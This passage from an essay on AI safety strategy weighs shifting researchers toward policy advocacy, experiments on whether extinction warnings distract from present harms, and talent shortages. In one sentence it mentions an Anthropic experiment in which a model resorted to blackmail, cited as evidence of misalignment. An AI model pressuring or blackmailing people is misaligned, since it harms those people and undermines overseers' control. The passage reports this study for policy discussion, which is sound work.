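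Advocates also depend on researchers for their material. The head of CeSIA shows policymakers Anthropic's blackmail experiment in every presentation, and calls it the best demonstration that leading models could be dangerously misaligned. A reader of the essay doubted that today's recommended safety measures would be sufficient. If they aren't, advocates could spend years winning rules that don't work. The author replied that companies have to adopt the measures, with outside tests and incident reports, before anyone can find out whether they are sufficient. That is a good argument for transparency laws, but a weaker one for expensive rules with unproven benefits.

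### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Some critics think more advocacy about extinction would do harm even if it worked. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes this view, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and calling for discussion of actual risks instead. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues from the perspective of poorer countries that wealthy countries' focus on extinction draws investment into the digital economy at the expense of people who are already suffering. It gives misinformation in Kenya as an example of an existing harm. It also cites a warning from Britain's House of Lords that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers.

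Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test for this kind of distraction. People who read the extinction headlines were still more worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses than about extinction. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered ratings of how serious immediate harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That would support the critics, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

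Readers can worry about two risks at once, but legislators' time and donors' money are more limited, so the experiments don't settle how those get divided. In international policy, at least, present harms seem to be getting more attention than extinction risk. About a third of the submissions to the UN consultation on AI mentioned "cyber", while fewer than 1% discussed human extinction or anything similar, according to the CeSIA essay. The essay also criticizes the fact that child safety was the main AI risk on the agenda at the last G7 summit.

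Critics have a stronger case about money inside AI safety, where a few donors decide what to fund. But a donor who cares mainly about extinction might not otherwise give that money to a group working on biased hiring software.

### Who would have to move

A shift towards advocacy would harm research more if senior people left than if beginners did. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, research groups have many promising beginners but too few senior people to supervise them. A research manager who left to lobby would be hard to replace, while a new graduate of a research fellowship competes with many others for the same jobs. Advocacy groups may also need experience more than they need extra people. The review found little recent information about their needs, but some unpublished data suggested that they need experienced political operators and people who understand both policy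 and the technology.

The reader who doubted the CeSIA essay's conclusion still thought that a fair number of researchers below the top tier should switch to advocacy if they were reasonably good at it and had the opportunity. Those conditions are sensible, since someone who is mediocre at research may be even worse at lobbying.

As a smaller change, Green-Lowe asks researchers to write about specific laws instead of general theory, and to spend eight hours getting each four-week paper to someone with the power to act on it. If all the researchers in his count did this, they would together spend about as many hours on advocacy as ten full-time advocates, without changing jobs.
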